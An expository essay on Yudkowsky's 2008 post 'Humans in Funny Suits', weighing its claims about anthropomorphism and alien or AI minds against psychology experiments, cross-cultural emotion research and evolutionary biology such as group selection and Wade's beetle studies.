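# Humans in Funny Suits: Yudkowsky's essay on imagining nonhuman minds

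## What the essay argues

*Humans in Funny Suits* is an essay about why people find it hard to imagine minds unlike their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, published it on 30 July 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about rationality that he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The title comes from science-fiction fandom, where a "human in a funny suit" is an alien who thinks like a human, whatever its body looks like. Yudkowsky treats such aliens as a symptom of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human thoughts, feelings or motives to nonhuman things. He thinks the same habit misleads people about AI.

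The essay is one of the Sequences, a long series of blog posts that later moved to the discussion forum LessWrong. A selection of them became the 2015 book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, where the essay appears in Part M, "Fragile Purposes", between "Belief in Intelligence" and "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". The book edition of *Humans in Funny Suits* is shorter than the blog post. It omits part of the opening joke and an entire example, about a girl in a torn dress, that is important to the argument.

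"Humans in Funny Suits" makes two claims without separating them, though they need different evidence. The first is that human intuition is an unreliable guide to nonhuman minds. The second is that nonhuman minds would be very unlike human ones. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. People might be very bad at guessing what an octopus wants even if its wants were quite ordinary, and a good theory could accurately predict a mind that was deeply strange.

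### From shape to mind

Yudkowsky begins with a mock defence of humanoid aliens. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar forms, supposedly explains why they all look like actors in makeup. According to this argument, intelligence needs hands, and hands have to come from a spare pair of legs, so an intelligent species must walk upright on the other two, each with one knee. Precise handling needs binocular vision, which means exactly two eyes. Speech needs ears, lips and a throat, and a face with no nose would put off potential mates. The aliens supposedly speak English because a civilisation could not run on gibberish.

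Each step sounds like biology, but the conclusion is ridiculous. Yudkowsky contrasts it with real animals. Kangaroos differ from us more than chimpanzees do, and frogs differ more than kangaroos. Insects have six legs, external skeletons and eyes with different optics. All these animals are related to us and use DNA. A species from another planet that shares no ancestor with us should differ from us more than an insect does.

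Yudkowsky writes that "the real problem is not shape, it is mind." An angular creature of pure crystal is still a human in a funny suit if she thinks like a person, and in practice she tends to think like an English speaker of the late twentieth or early twenty-first century. Even human cultures can differ more than most screenwriters' aliens differ from us: Yudkowsky found the buttoned-up Americans in the 1960 film *Psycho* more foreign than nearly all the aliens on television. To write a different culture, authors first have to see their own as one case among many. Seeing humanity that way is much harder, because no writer has lived outside it. Yudkowsky bets that the next alien or AI on screen will get angry and show it with a human facial expression.

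Yudkowsky thinks some authors do better. He recommends Jack Vance, whose humans from other cultures are stranger than most writers' aliens, and *The Mote in God's Eye* by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle. He rejects aliens who are merely incomprehensible and do whatever the plot needs. His worst example is a *Star Trek* episode in which a parallel species has independently written the preamble to the US Constitution, word for word.

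### Why people can predict one another

Yudkowsky holds that humans "are very much alike under our skulls" because they reproduce sexually, a thesis he calls the psychological unity of humankind. His argument concerns complex adaptations, meaning biological machinery with many interdependent parts. If a piece of mental machinery needs six genes, and each occurs independently in one person in ten, only one person in a million (0.1⁶) would receive all six, because reproduction reshuffles genes every generation. Selection can hardly build on a combination that rare. A new part spreads only where the parts it depends on are already common, so the finished machinery ends up in nearly everyone. People can still differ in size, strength, temperament and anything else that needs no new complex machinery.

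Yudkowsky had argued for this thesis at length a month earlier in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, and readers objected to it. In the comments on a LessWrong rerun of that post, one reader called it "more wrong than right" and credited the case against it to three earlier commenters. Another replied that the post's moral would hold even if the boldest claims about differences of sex, race and culture were all correct, because human minds would still fill a very small part of the space of possible minds. That reply assumes that the space is large, which is most of the difference claim. In the comments on *Humans in Funny Suits*, one reader proposed autism as an exception to psychological unity. Another, who is mildly autistic, answered that autistic people have no complex machinery of their own and are not entirely missing any of the usual machinery.

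Yudkowsky argues that ancestral humans tamed some animals and caught others in nets, but the only minds they had to model in detail were other human minds. (A commenter objected that hunters and prey must also have gained from reading each other. Yudkowsky's wording, "complexly so", allows for that.) A brain is far too complicated to work out neuron by neuron, and nobody understands brains well enough to build one. But each person already has a working brain, and can predict another person's mind by making their own brain imitate it. Yudkowsky calls this shortcut empathic inference.

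In rough outline, the predictor takes on a shadow of the other person's beliefs and anger, lets their own brain run, and sees what it would do. This requires no agreement or sympathy. You may not be angry at yourself, but you can tell that someone who was, and who thought you were godless scum, might try to hurt you. The two people don't have to be in the same state either, because the predictor can change which beliefs and feelings to take on. Their underlying brain machinery does have to match, and Yudkowsky thinks it does between humans because of their psychological unity.

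A person can't set their own brain to imitate a mind whose machinery is different. Someone told that an alien grew up in four spatial dimensions still can't make their visual cortex see as the alien would. Yudkowsky thinks the same holds for emotions that a human has never felt. He imagines an alien with no sense of humour watching the Marx Brothers, with no idea what is going on or why anyone would seek out the experience. He adds that there is no need to pity it, since "you've never antled", an invented verb for some pleasure of the alien's that is as closed to us as comedy is to the alien. He compares suggesting that the alien simply needs better jokes to speaking English loudly and slowly to foreigners in the hope that they will understand.

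### Projection that nobody notices

People can notice when they fail to imagine an unfamiliar emotion. Yudkowsky uses old magazine covers, which showed monsters carrying off girls in torn dresses, to illustrate a failure of imagination that people don't notice. He doubts that the artists had any theory of alien biology on which a monster would desire a woman. The girl looked sexy to them, and they took sexiness to be a property of the girl and the dress that didn't depend on who was looking, so they never asked what the monster would feel. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky calls this the mind projection fallacy, the physicist E. T. Jaynes's term for mistaking a feature of one's own mind for a feature of the world.

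If Yudkowsky is right about the artists, resolving to stop thinking like a human won't help much. People who try can only catch the assumptions they recognise as human, and the torn dress didn't feel like an assumption to the artists. He writes that anthropomorphism "cannot be excised by a simple act of will".

Yudkowsky also argues that laughter can be beautiful and valuable even if not every possible mind would value it. He rejects the inference that humour is an accident and doesn't matter because a perfectly good mind might have no sense of humour. He thinks some values may be universal among humans, but he gives up on values that would hold for all minds. This matters in practice because a person who thinks that every intelligence must come to love what humans love has little reason to worry about what an AI will want.

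### What supports each claim

Nearly all of this supports the claim about intuition. The account of the ancestors, the mechanics of empathic inference and the torn dress example together explain why people would imagine a nonhuman mind as humanlike whether or not it was. That is a good reason to distrust their guesses, but it isn't evidence about the mind itself. If every alien in the galaxy did have a sense of humour, humans would still imagine humorous aliens for the same bad reason, and they would be right only by luck.

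Dacey, in *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias*, makes the same distinction for animals. He argues that people unconsciously interpret animal behaviour as they interpret human behaviour, and that this probably causes errors in many cases, though not in all. Testing is needed to find out which. A person can therefore distrust the intuition without concluding that animals are unintelligent or have no minds. Applied to aliens and machines, Dacey's caution is a reason to avoid overconfidence in either direction, because learning that a belief came from a biased process removes a reason for holding it but gives no reason to believe the opposite.

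Much less of the essay supports the claim that nonhuman minds would differ from human ones. Yudkowsky argues by analogy with insects, since evolution has produced very different bodies even among related species. He also argues that emotions can't be required for building complex machines, because natural selection builds them without having any emotions. The psychological unity of humankind supports the claim only indirectly. It explains why humans resemble one another, but leaves open what a species that reproduces differently would be like. Yudkowsky asks whether the aliens have sex like insects, swap bits of genetic material like bacteria or form colonies like fungi, but he doesn't answer. He also doesn't estimate how likely any particular kind of mind is. People's inability to imagine a mind without humour doesn't show that such minds exist, or that anyone is likely to meet or build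 one.

### The argument about AI

Yudkowsky had been making the case about machines since *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length plan for building a benevolent AI. He gave a chapter there to anthropomorphism, which he called "the curse of futurists", and explained it the same way he would in 2008. Humans evolved automatic assumptions for dealing with other minds, and because the only intelligent minds around were human, those assumptions have no built-in limit on where they apply. He also remarked that almost everyone agrees in the abstract that AIs will be alien but is still shocked by specific examples.

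Yudkowsky's example is a punch in the nose. A human who gets punched will usually punch back, and adrenaline rises and fists close before any conscious thought. Yudkowsky asks what an AI would do if nobody had built that reflex into it. A very young AI might notice that a fist had hit its nose and decide to stand somewhere else. A more experienced one would realise that the fist was aimed and would follow it, and would start to wonder what the human wanted. It might ask whether the punch served some purpose, and whether it should occasionally punch its own nose. It would not think of hitting back, because that seems only to hurt a human, which the AI has no reason to want. Retaliation is useful because it deters attackers who expect it, but humans feel the urge to retaliate without working this out.

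Even the idea of being attacked depends on other concepts that an AI may not have. In another example, a technophobe removes one gigabyte of memory from an AI that needs 512 gigabytes to control a city's traffic. The AI can recognize that the loss makes congestion harder to model. To see the loss as hostility, it would need a concept of a self that someone could hate, as distinct from a memory bank or a traffic plan that someone could damage.

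The example makes the claim about how minds can differ concrete, which "Humans in Funny Suits" doesn't. It also depends on the stipulation that the AI starts as a blank slate. Yudkowsky concedes that a real AI would probably have read archives of the internet and come across thousands or millions of hints that humans punch back. Knowing that humans retaliate is different from wanting to retaliate, and his argument depends on an AI being able to do the first without the second.

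Yudkowsky (2008) returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. A draft dated 31 August 2006, some two years before publication, opens with the warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. The torn dress appears there too. The chapter also argues, as *Humans in Funny Suits* only hints, that "artificial intelligence" covers a far wider range of possible minds than "human" does, with all of humanity in one small part of that range. This is Yudkowsky's most direct support for the difference claim in these years, but it is weaker than it looks, because the number of possible designs doesn't determine which ones engineers will build.

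### Early objections

Early commenters on *Humans in Funny Suits* defended science fiction writers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that authors might reasonably expect to fail at portraying real aliens and decide to tell a good story instead. Without actual aliens to study, he wrote, perhaps the best anyone can do is write "hypothetical humans", who differ from us in one or two respects that the author wants to explore. His example was the middle third of Isaac Asimov's *The Gods Themselves*, about family life in a species with three sexes. Others added that strange aliens are expensive to film and that audiences find them hard to care about. One commenter accepted all these reasons but called them irrelevant, because the essay was about a bias, and science fiction was a good way to show what the bias is but not why it matters.

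A reader called OrphanWilde renewed the complaint in 2012, when MinibearRex (2012) reposted the essay for discussion on LessWrong. OrphanWilde wrote that calling *Star Trek* a failure of imagination makes sense only if the show was trying to depict actual contact with aliens, and that it was telling stories about humanity. *The Aliens Are Us* (Lichfield, Adams and Brooks, 2016) later developed the idea further. In the lead essay, Gideon Lichfield argues that fiction invites readers to put themselves in a character's position and ask what they would do. This is empathic inference, so the audience's human limits constrain the story even if the author has escaped them. Lichfield imagines a novel that alternates between a human narrative and an alien one whose values no human could compare with their own, and doubts that anyone would want to read the alien half.

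These objections are stronger than the reply in the thread allowed. If authors have good reasons to write humanlike aliens, then humanlike aliens are poor evidence that authors can't think of anything else. The magazine covers have the same problem, since an artist who knew that monsters don't desire women might still have painted what sold. The intuition claim may well be true, but it needs evidence from experiments in which people are actually trying to imagine something alien.

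Another early commenter argued that the essay's advice was not very useful. In the commenter's view, a general warning about bias only makes people less certain about everything, whereas people warned about their judgment when drunk learn when to be less certain. The commenter called "beware of assuming aliens are like you" "very weak advice" and said Yudkowsky should have named the situations or features where the error is most likely. This criticism is fair to the essay, which gives anger, lust and humour as examples but offers no general rule. It is less fair to Yudkowsky's work as a whole, because he had described the 2001 book as an attempt to track down particular features of human thought that people wrongly expect in AIs, and the book discusses retaliation and selfishness at length.

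The last complaint is about tone. In the 2012 discussion, a commenter named stcredzero worried that stressing how alien an alien mind must be, as a guard against complacency, was creating "another kind of 'woo'", slang for mystical talk. Yudkowsky's scorn for conveniently incomprehensible aliens suggests that he would share the worry. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, gives a fuller answer. It describes both anthropomorphism and the opposite error, mechanomorphism, which is assuming that an AI must behave like a stereotypical machine. The chess champion Garry Kasparov made that mistake in 1989 when he declared that no machine would ever beat him. Yudkowsky and Soares reject both kinds of argument even when the conclusion suits them, as with the prediction that AIs will turn on humanity because they resent unpaid work. They propose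 reasoning from how a system is made and how it behaves, which involves nothing mystical.

A commenter in the 2008 thread addressed the difference claim by asking how alien intelligences would be if they "grew up" in our culture, under pressure to function well when dealing with us. The question was hypothetical then, but developers have since trained language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so people can now investigate whether such models are alien or essentially human.

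## Experiments on how people imagine and read other minds

Well before 2008, psychologists were asking people to imagine aliens in laboratories, without an audience to please or a costume budget to limit them. In *Structured Imagination* (1994), Thomas Ward had students draw and describe animals from an imaginary planet. Like animals on Earth, most of the creatures had sense organs, limbs and symmetrical bodies. In a later experiment, 71 psychology students did a similar task, and 91% of their creatures were symmetrical, 99% had at least one familiar sense organ, such as eyes, and 97% had at least one familiar kind of limb. The pattern is so regular that *Cultural Variations in Evaluation of Creative Work*, which compared Russians with Emiratis, coded each drawing for symmetry, two eyes and four limbs.

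Forty-five of the 71 students named a particular Earth animal that had influenced the alien they imagined. Humans were the most common, with 12 mentions, even though people rarely think of themselves as animals. When 30 other students listed the first 20 animals that came to mind, only one included humans.

The students may have had good reasons to draw Earthlike creatures. Eyes and legs are useful here and might be useful elsewhere, and the students may have taken the word "animal" as a request for something Earthlike. In *Task Demands and Generative Thinking*, Ward and Sifonis (1997) tested how far instructions could change the results by dividing 105 college students into three groups. One group, told to make creatures as wildly different from Earth animals as possible, was just as likely as the control group to draw symmetrical creatures with standard senses and limbs. Their creatures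 differed mostly in the number of eyes or legs. Another group was told to imagine "things that might live" on the planet, with no initial request for drawings or for animals. These students departed from the usual body plan more often, but 75% still gave their creatures standard senses and limbs.

### From bodies to minds

These experiments test how people imagine bodies, but Yudkowsky's complaint was about how they imagine minds. A few results come closer to it. *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task* (Marsh, Bink and Hicks, 1999) describes Ward's finding that students told to draw an intelligent alien often drew a humanoid with clothes and tools. Students who had heard nothing about intelligence did so much less often. Thinking of the alien as intelligent apparently led students to give it a humanlike body.

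In their first experiment, Marsh and colleagues showed 23 students three sample creatures that all had fangs, spikes and weapons, and told them not to copy anything. Another 21 students saw no samples. The researchers then counted horns, claws and armour, which also suggest hostility but were not among the features the samples shared. On average, creatures by students who had seen the samples had 12% of these extra features, against 3% for the others. Across three experiments, only 4 of the 142 people who saw hostile samples both mentioned hostility and could name at least one shared feature.

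This is the best laboratory parallel to Yudkowsky's torn dress, because the students drew an assumption about the aliens' character into their pictures without realizing it. The researchers got a similar result by having students unscramble hostile sentences beforehand, but that result deserves less trust. A 2018 replication project led by Randy McCarthy tested across many laboratories whether unscrambling such sentences changed how hostile people judged a character to be, and found almost no effect.

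### Stories about God and a supercomputer

God is a harder test than an invented animal because many people explicitly believe that God's mind lacks human limits. *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (Barrett and Keil, 1996) compared what students said they believed about God with what they remembered from stories about God. Of 18 students who answered a questionnaire, 17 agreed that God can do many mental things at once. The students also heard short stories, including one about a boy trapped in a river who prays while God is answering a prayer elsewhere. Before long, God moves a rock and frees him. The students then had to say whether the story had included certain information, such as that God had just finished answering the other prayer.

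The story doesn't say that God deals with one prayer at a time, but people who picture him that way tend to remember that it does. The students were right on 86.2% of the questions about ordinary facts, but on only 38.8% of the questions that tested whether they had given God human limits. The right answer to every question of the second kind was "no", and guessing would have produced a score of about 50%.

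Barrett and Keil gave the same stories to 15 other students, with God replaced by "Uncomp", a fictional supercomputer made of sensors and effectors covering the whole Earth. It had no central processor and could do many things at once. Fourteen students got full marks on a quiz about this description, and the other missed one question. The students still answered only 49.1% of the questions about human limits correctly, and some remembered Uncomp moving, although the description said its parts didn't move.

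Poor memory could explain some of these errors, so Barrett and Keil let about 80 other students keep the text in front of them and take as long as they liked. To allow for general carelessness, they divided each student's accuracy on the questions about human limits by that student's accuracy on ordinary facts.

| Main character, and what readers had to go on | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three invented beings, with written descriptions to consult | 92.5% |
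| God, after rating a list of God's properties | 76.6% |
| God, however the reader wished | 62.2% |
| God, with an instruction to think of God as "radically different from a human" | 55.9% |
| Superman | 46.1% |

Telling readers to think of God as radically different didn't work. It is almost exactly the act of will that *Humans in Funny Suits* says cannot work. Readers given this instruction did slightly worse than those who could think of God however they wished, though the difference was not statistically significant. But readers with written descriptions made very few errors, so people can avoid anthropomorphism when they have specific facts about the other mind at hand and time to use them. Barrett and Keil warn that careful reading with the text available doesn't show that anyone could do this in ordinary conversation.

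The wording of the stories might have caused these errors. In one story, God is looking at a rock when a herd of cattle charges past. God watches the cattle go and then "finished looking at the rock", which could suggest to any reader that God looks at one thing at a time. Readers rarely gave human limits to invented beings in the same stories, but this is only partial evidence against that explanation because those readers could look up the relevant facts. The readers who rated God's properties provide better evidence. They endorsed the relevant nonhuman properties 80% of the time, and the researchers told them they could use their ratings, but they still made many more errors than readers of the invented beings' stories. In a further study, 13 students retold four stories in their own words with no recall questions to prompt them, and half of the 52 retellings gave God human limits that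 weren't in the original. One student wrote that the noise of a jet had stopped God from hearing the birds.

The samples were small, and the stories tested location, senses and attention, not desires or emotions. Later research suggests that people find it harder to stop imagining a humanlike mind than a humanlike body. Participants in *Attributes of God* (2016) were significantly more willing to attribute human psychological properties to God than human physiological ones. In a 2015 review, Heiphetz and colleagues conclude that adults distinguish God's mind from human minds when asked directly, but do so much less in their implicit responses. Children's answers often resemble the adults' implicit ones. The reviewers offer three explanations that could all be true: people start from a human mind and adjust too little, they keep what adults told them as children, or the habit is a by-product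 of evolution. Only the last resembles Yudkowsky's account of ancestors who had to model other humans.

### When people anthropomorphize more

An early commenter complained that Yudkowsky had not said when people are most likely to make the error. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo had already proposed a three-factor theory of this in *On Seeing Human* (2007). The first factor is how easily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they start there and correct themselves if they have better information and the time to use it. The other two factors are motives. People anthropomorphize more when they badly want to predict or control something, and when they lack human company.

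Later experiments by the same researchers and their colleagues supported both motives. Lonely people were more likely to attribute humanlike mental states to gadgets, and people were more likely to see minds in gadgets that behaved unpredictably. The theory also fits Barrett and Keil's results, since the written descriptions gave people better information than a bare instruction did. Barlev (2019) discusses a related suggestion that people first form their ideas of extraordinary beings by borrowing their concept of a person.

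Conversation is probably another strong trigger. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) argues that people tend to assume there is a mind behind fluent, responsive language because until recently only humans produced it. Capraro cites earlier experiments which found that people apply social rules to computers even when they know the machines are artificial.

These findings suggest that intuition should mislead people most when they know little about a mind, badly want to predict it and can talk to it, and less as they learn more. Yudkowsky's account of the ancestral environment doesn't predict those differences, but is consistent with them.

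### Whether all humans make the same faces

Yudkowsky also writes that joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise appear in every known culture, and that people everywhere show them with the same facial expressions. The classic evidence comes from *Constants Across Cultures in the Face and Emotion* (1971), by Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen. They tested 189 adults and 130 children of the Fore people in the New Guinea highlands, choosing people who had had very little contact with the West. Participants heard a brief story, such as one about a person whose child had died, and picked the matching face from two or three photographs. Most picked the face that Westerners would expect, although the adults did not reliably tell fear from surprise.

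This method gives participants a lot of help, because the story supplies the emotion and someone choosing between two or three faces can get the answer by elimination. Maria Gendron and colleagues removed much of that help in 2014, when they asked Himba people in Namibia and Americans to sort photographs of posed expressions into piles by emotion. The Americans' piles roughly followed the supposedly universal categories, and the Himba's did not. When the researchers gave participants emotion words, both groups' piles moved closer to those categories, but large differences remained.

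In 2016, Carlos Crivelli and colleagues found a sharper disagreement in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea. Westerners see fear in a gasping face with wide eyes, but Trobriand adolescents consistently matched it with anger and threat. When the researchers asked in a second study which face was threatening, Trobrianders chose the gasping face and Spaniards chose a scowl.

The 2019 review *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, led by Lisa Feldman Barrett, concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But they also express the same emotion in many other ways, and the same facial movements can go with different emotions. In 2021, Alan Cowen and colleagues reported more consistency. They used a neural network to identify 16 kinds of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries, and checked which expressions appeared in which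 contexts, such as weddings or sporting events. About 70% of the associations between expression and context held across 12 regions of the world. But the network had learned its categories from English-speaking raters, and the context of a video doesn't show what each person in it is feeling.

Together, these studies support common tendencies in facial expression, but Yudkowsky's sentence is too strong. This weakens his case for psychological unity, since a shared set of facial expressions was his most concrete example of it. It doesn't refute the thesis, which is about complex inherited machinery, because people with the same machinery could still learn different expressions or learn to read the same ones differently. But people share fewer cues for empathic inference than he supposed. A Spaniard who relies on their own reactions to interpret a Trobriander's gasp may see fear where the Trobriander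 means a threat.

Yudkowsky's bet about screen aliens looks better. If a scowl isn't a reliable sign of anger even among humans, there is even less reason to expect a species with no human ancestors to scowl when angry. Screenwriters who make their aliens do so may be projecting the habits of their own culture as well as those of their species.

### Imitation and its rival

Yudkowsky thinks empathic inference is the only way anyone can even try to understand another person's brain. It is a form of what philosophers call simulation theory. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed a version in 1986, and Alvin Goldman later developed it at length. According to the main rival, theory-theory, people rely on generalisations about how beliefs, desires and behaviour are related. Some of its supporters think children learn these generalisations much as scientists learn about the world, by revising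 their ideas when predictions fail.

People's mistakes are evidence that they predict other minds by simulating them. Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein (2003) asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water. Those who had just exercised were more likely than those who hadn't to think thirst would trouble the hikers most. They seem to have used their own state to predict the hikers' without correcting for the difference.

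Other mistakes are harder to explain by simulation. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. Almost nobody expects this. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols argued that someone who simulated the shoppers with the same mental machinery should make the same choice and so predict it. Defenders of simulation reply that imagining a row of stockings isn't the same input as looking at one. They may be right, but their reply makes the theory harder to test.

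The most relevant evidence comes from people who lack a feeling that nearly everyone else has. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) studied 12 patients born unable to feel pain. The patients judged pain from facial expressions about as well as other people did, but they tended to underestimate the pain of an injury when they couldn't see or hear the victim react. They are in a similar position to Yudkowsky's alien watching the Marx Brothers, and they can still work out a good deal about what they have never felt if they can observe how others behave.

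Yudkowsky leaves out this possibility because he considers only imitating a brain and working it out as a physical system. A third way is to generalise about behaviour, which requires neither a matching brain nor a map of its neurons. He comes close to conceding this when he calls natural selection a "Real Alien". With the help of experiments and mathematics, biologists learned to predict it by no longer putting themselves in its place. He recalls that this change took a major academic fight.

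People could in principle learn about a nonhuman mind in the same way, so the limits of empathy don't make such a mind unknowable. But they would need observations, and nobody has observed an alien. The remaining evidence is what biologists know about how evolution produces minds on Earth.

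## What evolution suggests about other minds

Natural selection produced every animal mind on Earth. *Humans in Funny Suits* presents it as the "Real Alien", which builds complex machines but has no emotions. It also has no foresight. Gene variants that cause more copies of themselves to survive become more common, regardless of the later consequences.

The results of evolution can be perverse. Sinervo (1997), in *Levels of Selection*, describes a gene variant in mice called the t-allele. A male with one copy passes it to 85–95% of his sperm, instead of the usual half, so the variant spreads fast. Males with two copies are sterile. A breeder would not want the variant in a colony, but it keeps spreading until sterile males are common enough to hold it back.

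This example supports the difference claim less than it seems to, because natural selection isn't a mind. It has no beliefs or plans, and an animal that has to make decisions in real time may still need something like emotions. The example is more useful for the intuition claim, because biologists once predicted what this unfamiliar process would do, and others could check the predictions.

### Predators that were supposed to hold back

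In 1962 the zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own breeding so that their group doesn't use up its food. Groups that bred too much would die out, and restrained groups would replace them. This is a form of group selection, in which some groups survive or multiply more than others. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), Yudkowsky writes that Warder Allee and J. L. Brereton also expected predators to limit their breeding. The idea spread beyond biology. In *On The False Allure of Group Selection*, Tooby (2023) recalls that the anthropologist Marvin Harris once explained warfare and male supremacy as a form of population control.

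The difficulty is that restraint becomes rarer within each group. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the parents in a population are restrained and leave 4 surviving offspring each, while the rest leave 6. If offspring take after their parents, the restrained share falls from 50% to 40% in one generation, to about 31% in the next, and to below 2% after ten. The example has to use surviving offspring because an animal that lays fewer eggs may raise more young. That kind of moderation benefits the parent, so it can evolve without group selection.

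Restraint can still spread if its benefits go mostly to other restrained animals. Yudkowsky gives the condition as C/B < F<sub>ST</sub>, where C is the reproductive loss to the restrained animal, B is the reproductive gain to its neighbours and F<sub>ST</sub> is their average relatedness to it. In the illustration, a restrained animal has 2 fewer offspring. If its restraint saved the neighbours 10 offspring in total, their relatedness to it would have to exceed 0.2, which is between that of first cousins (0.125) and half-siblings (0.25). The foxes that hunt the same rabbits are unlikely to be that closely related on average.

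Yudkowsky also cites a simulation in which altruism reduced an animal's fitness by 3%, each group had 25 members, and all-altruist groups did twice as well as selfish ones. Altruists and selfish animals coexisted, but the altruists disappeared when either the group size or the fitness loss doubled. George Williams had made the general case against Wynne-Edwards in 1966, and most biologists came to accept it. Sinervo adds that individuals reproduce much faster than groups die out, so cheats usually have time to take over.

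### What Wade's beetles did

Michael Wade then tried group selection on flour beetles in the laboratory, and described the experiments in a 1976 paper, *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*. He started each population with 16 adults, counted the adults after 37 days, and used the counts to choose which populations would supply the founders of the next round. In one treatment he favoured the largest populations and in another the smallest. In a control treatment he didn't select among populations, to see what selection among individuals did by itself.

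The selected populations changed within three or four generations, and at times differed from the controls by more than 200%. The controls changed too, falling from more than 200 adults to about 50 over nine rounds. Further tests showed that the differences between treatments came partly from how many eggs the beetles produced, development time, body weight and cannibalism.

In Yudkowsky's retelling, Wade selected for small insect populations to see whether the insects would restrain their breeding, but instead "the adults adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae". Yudkowsky repeated this almost word for word in *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008), and the book version cites Wade's 1976 paper.

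The retelling is right that Wade selected for small populations and that cannibalism was part of the response, but it is wrong or misleading on other points. Wade's summary of the paper doesn't mention female larvae. *Tribolium beetles as a model system in evolution and ecology* (Pointer, Gage and Spurgin, 2021) notes that young beetles are easiest to sex once they become pupae, so female larvae would have been hard to single out. The same review reports that females are the more voracious cannibals, so Yudkowsky may have confused the cannibals with their victims, though that is a guess. Cannibalism normally helps regulate these beetles' numbers, so it wasn't a new adaptation. Wade's selection changed how much of it they did.

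The omission of fecundity matters more. If differences in fecundity helped make some populations smaller, their beetles presumably laid fewer eggs than those in the large populations, which is closer to restrained breeding than what Yudkowsky describes. He also leaves out the populations that Wade selected for large size, which responded to group selection too.

### Whether the biologists were projecting

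*Anthropomorphic Optimism* attributes the biologists' mistake to the way people search for solutions. A tribe facing a food shortage might agree to have one child per couple. Nobody would propose having as many children as possible and then eating one another's daughters, because human brains filter out ideas that people would find so repellent, but natural selection has no such filter. Yudkowsky thinks the biologists came up with restraint because it appealed to them, and then found evolutionary reasons for it.

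That is plausible, but he gives no evidence about how any of them reached the idea. A commenter on the 2007 post suggested a more ordinary route, that many species do breed below their maximum and biologists wanted to know why. This fits Wynne-Edwards, who had written in the 1930s about fulmars, a kind of seabird, that skip breeding in some years. He may have started with a real observation and explained it badly. The episode shows that experts can be wrong about an unfamiliar process for years, but it is weaker evidence that they were wrong because they were thinking like humans.

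The scientific dispute also ended less neatly than the story suggests. One reader objected in a comment that the beetles prove group selection works, because their populations stayed small, whatever the means. Another replied that Yudkowsky accepted some kinds of group selection and was criticising the idea that it would favour genes that help the group but harm the individual. Yudkowsky says that group selection later revived in a very different form, but he calls the conditions Wade created "nigh impossible" in nature, and Wade disagrees.

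Wade co-wrote *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (Marín, Clark and colleagues, 2026), which found 280 studies of selection at more than one level, 100 of them in natural populations. Studies only had to measure selection at different levels to be included, and in some of them selection among individuals was the stronger force. The review doesn't vindicate Wynne-Edwards's idea of self-denying animals, but it makes group selection look less unusual than Yudkowsky's account does. The t-allele may be a natural case of group selection. Mice live in small groups, often with only two breeding males, and a group dies out if both are sterile. That could explain why the variant's frequency was 36% in the wild when the biologist Richard Lewontin's calculations predicted 70%.

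Group selection can also have results that people like. Indiana University's *IU biologist's landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026) describes how William Muir bred hens from the most productive cages instead of choosing the most productive birds. By the sixth generation, deaths from pecking had fallen from 68% to under 9%, and egg production had more than doubled. The hens in each cage were siblings, so some biologists prefer to call this kin selection. David Sloan Wilson rejects that in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*. Someone who expected an ugly result because of the beetles would have been wrong about the hens. Predicting either result requires knowing what the breeder is selecting for and what the animals can do.

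### Why alien minds might be familiar

There are serious arguments for convergence, though Yudkowsky's joke about aliens with exactly two eyes makes it sound silly. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that people would be able to converse with intelligent aliens because every problem solver has limited time, space and materials. An intelligence has to represent objects, causes and goals in some way and decide how to use its resources.

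Minsky also argued that some useful ideas are much simpler than any alternative, so different minds searching for solutions will tend to find the same ones. His main example was arithmetic. He and a student, Daniel Bobrow, had run thousands of the simplest computing machines. Most of the machines stopped, erased their data or got stuck in loops, and the few that did something more interesting were in effect counting. Minsky thought an alien civilisation would come across arithmetic for the same reason.

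In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020), the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum argues that natural selection should operate wherever there is complex life, so much of what biologists know about animal behaviour should apply elsewhere. He argues that aliens would need energy and compete for it, and that some would gain by moving, signalling or cooperating, though he makes few claims about what they are made of. He expects a species that builds technology to be social and to have something like language, because individuals couldn't build it alone.

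These arguments are the best case against the difference claim, and they succeed against its broadest form. If Minsky is right, the space of possible minds may be huge, but the part containing capable minds is much smaller. However, both arguments are mostly about abilities and strategies, while Yudkowsky's examples are mostly about feelings and values. An alien that was excellent at arithmetic could still fail to find the Marx Brothers funny. Kershenbaum's argument also applies only to evolved minds, whereas Minsky meant his to cover machines.

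### Crows and octopuses

Birds are a good test because their last common ancestor with mammals lived about 320 million years ago. In 2024 Diana Liao and colleagues reported that three carrion crows had learned to make one to four calls in response to different cues. The sound of the first call predicted how many would follow, so the crows seem to have planned the number in advance. Birds may have evolved the brain circuits for such abilities separately from mammals. In 2025 Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared developing brains in chicks, mice and geckos. They concluded that birds and mammals had independently evolved similar circuits for processing sensory information, built from neurons that form in different places and at different times.

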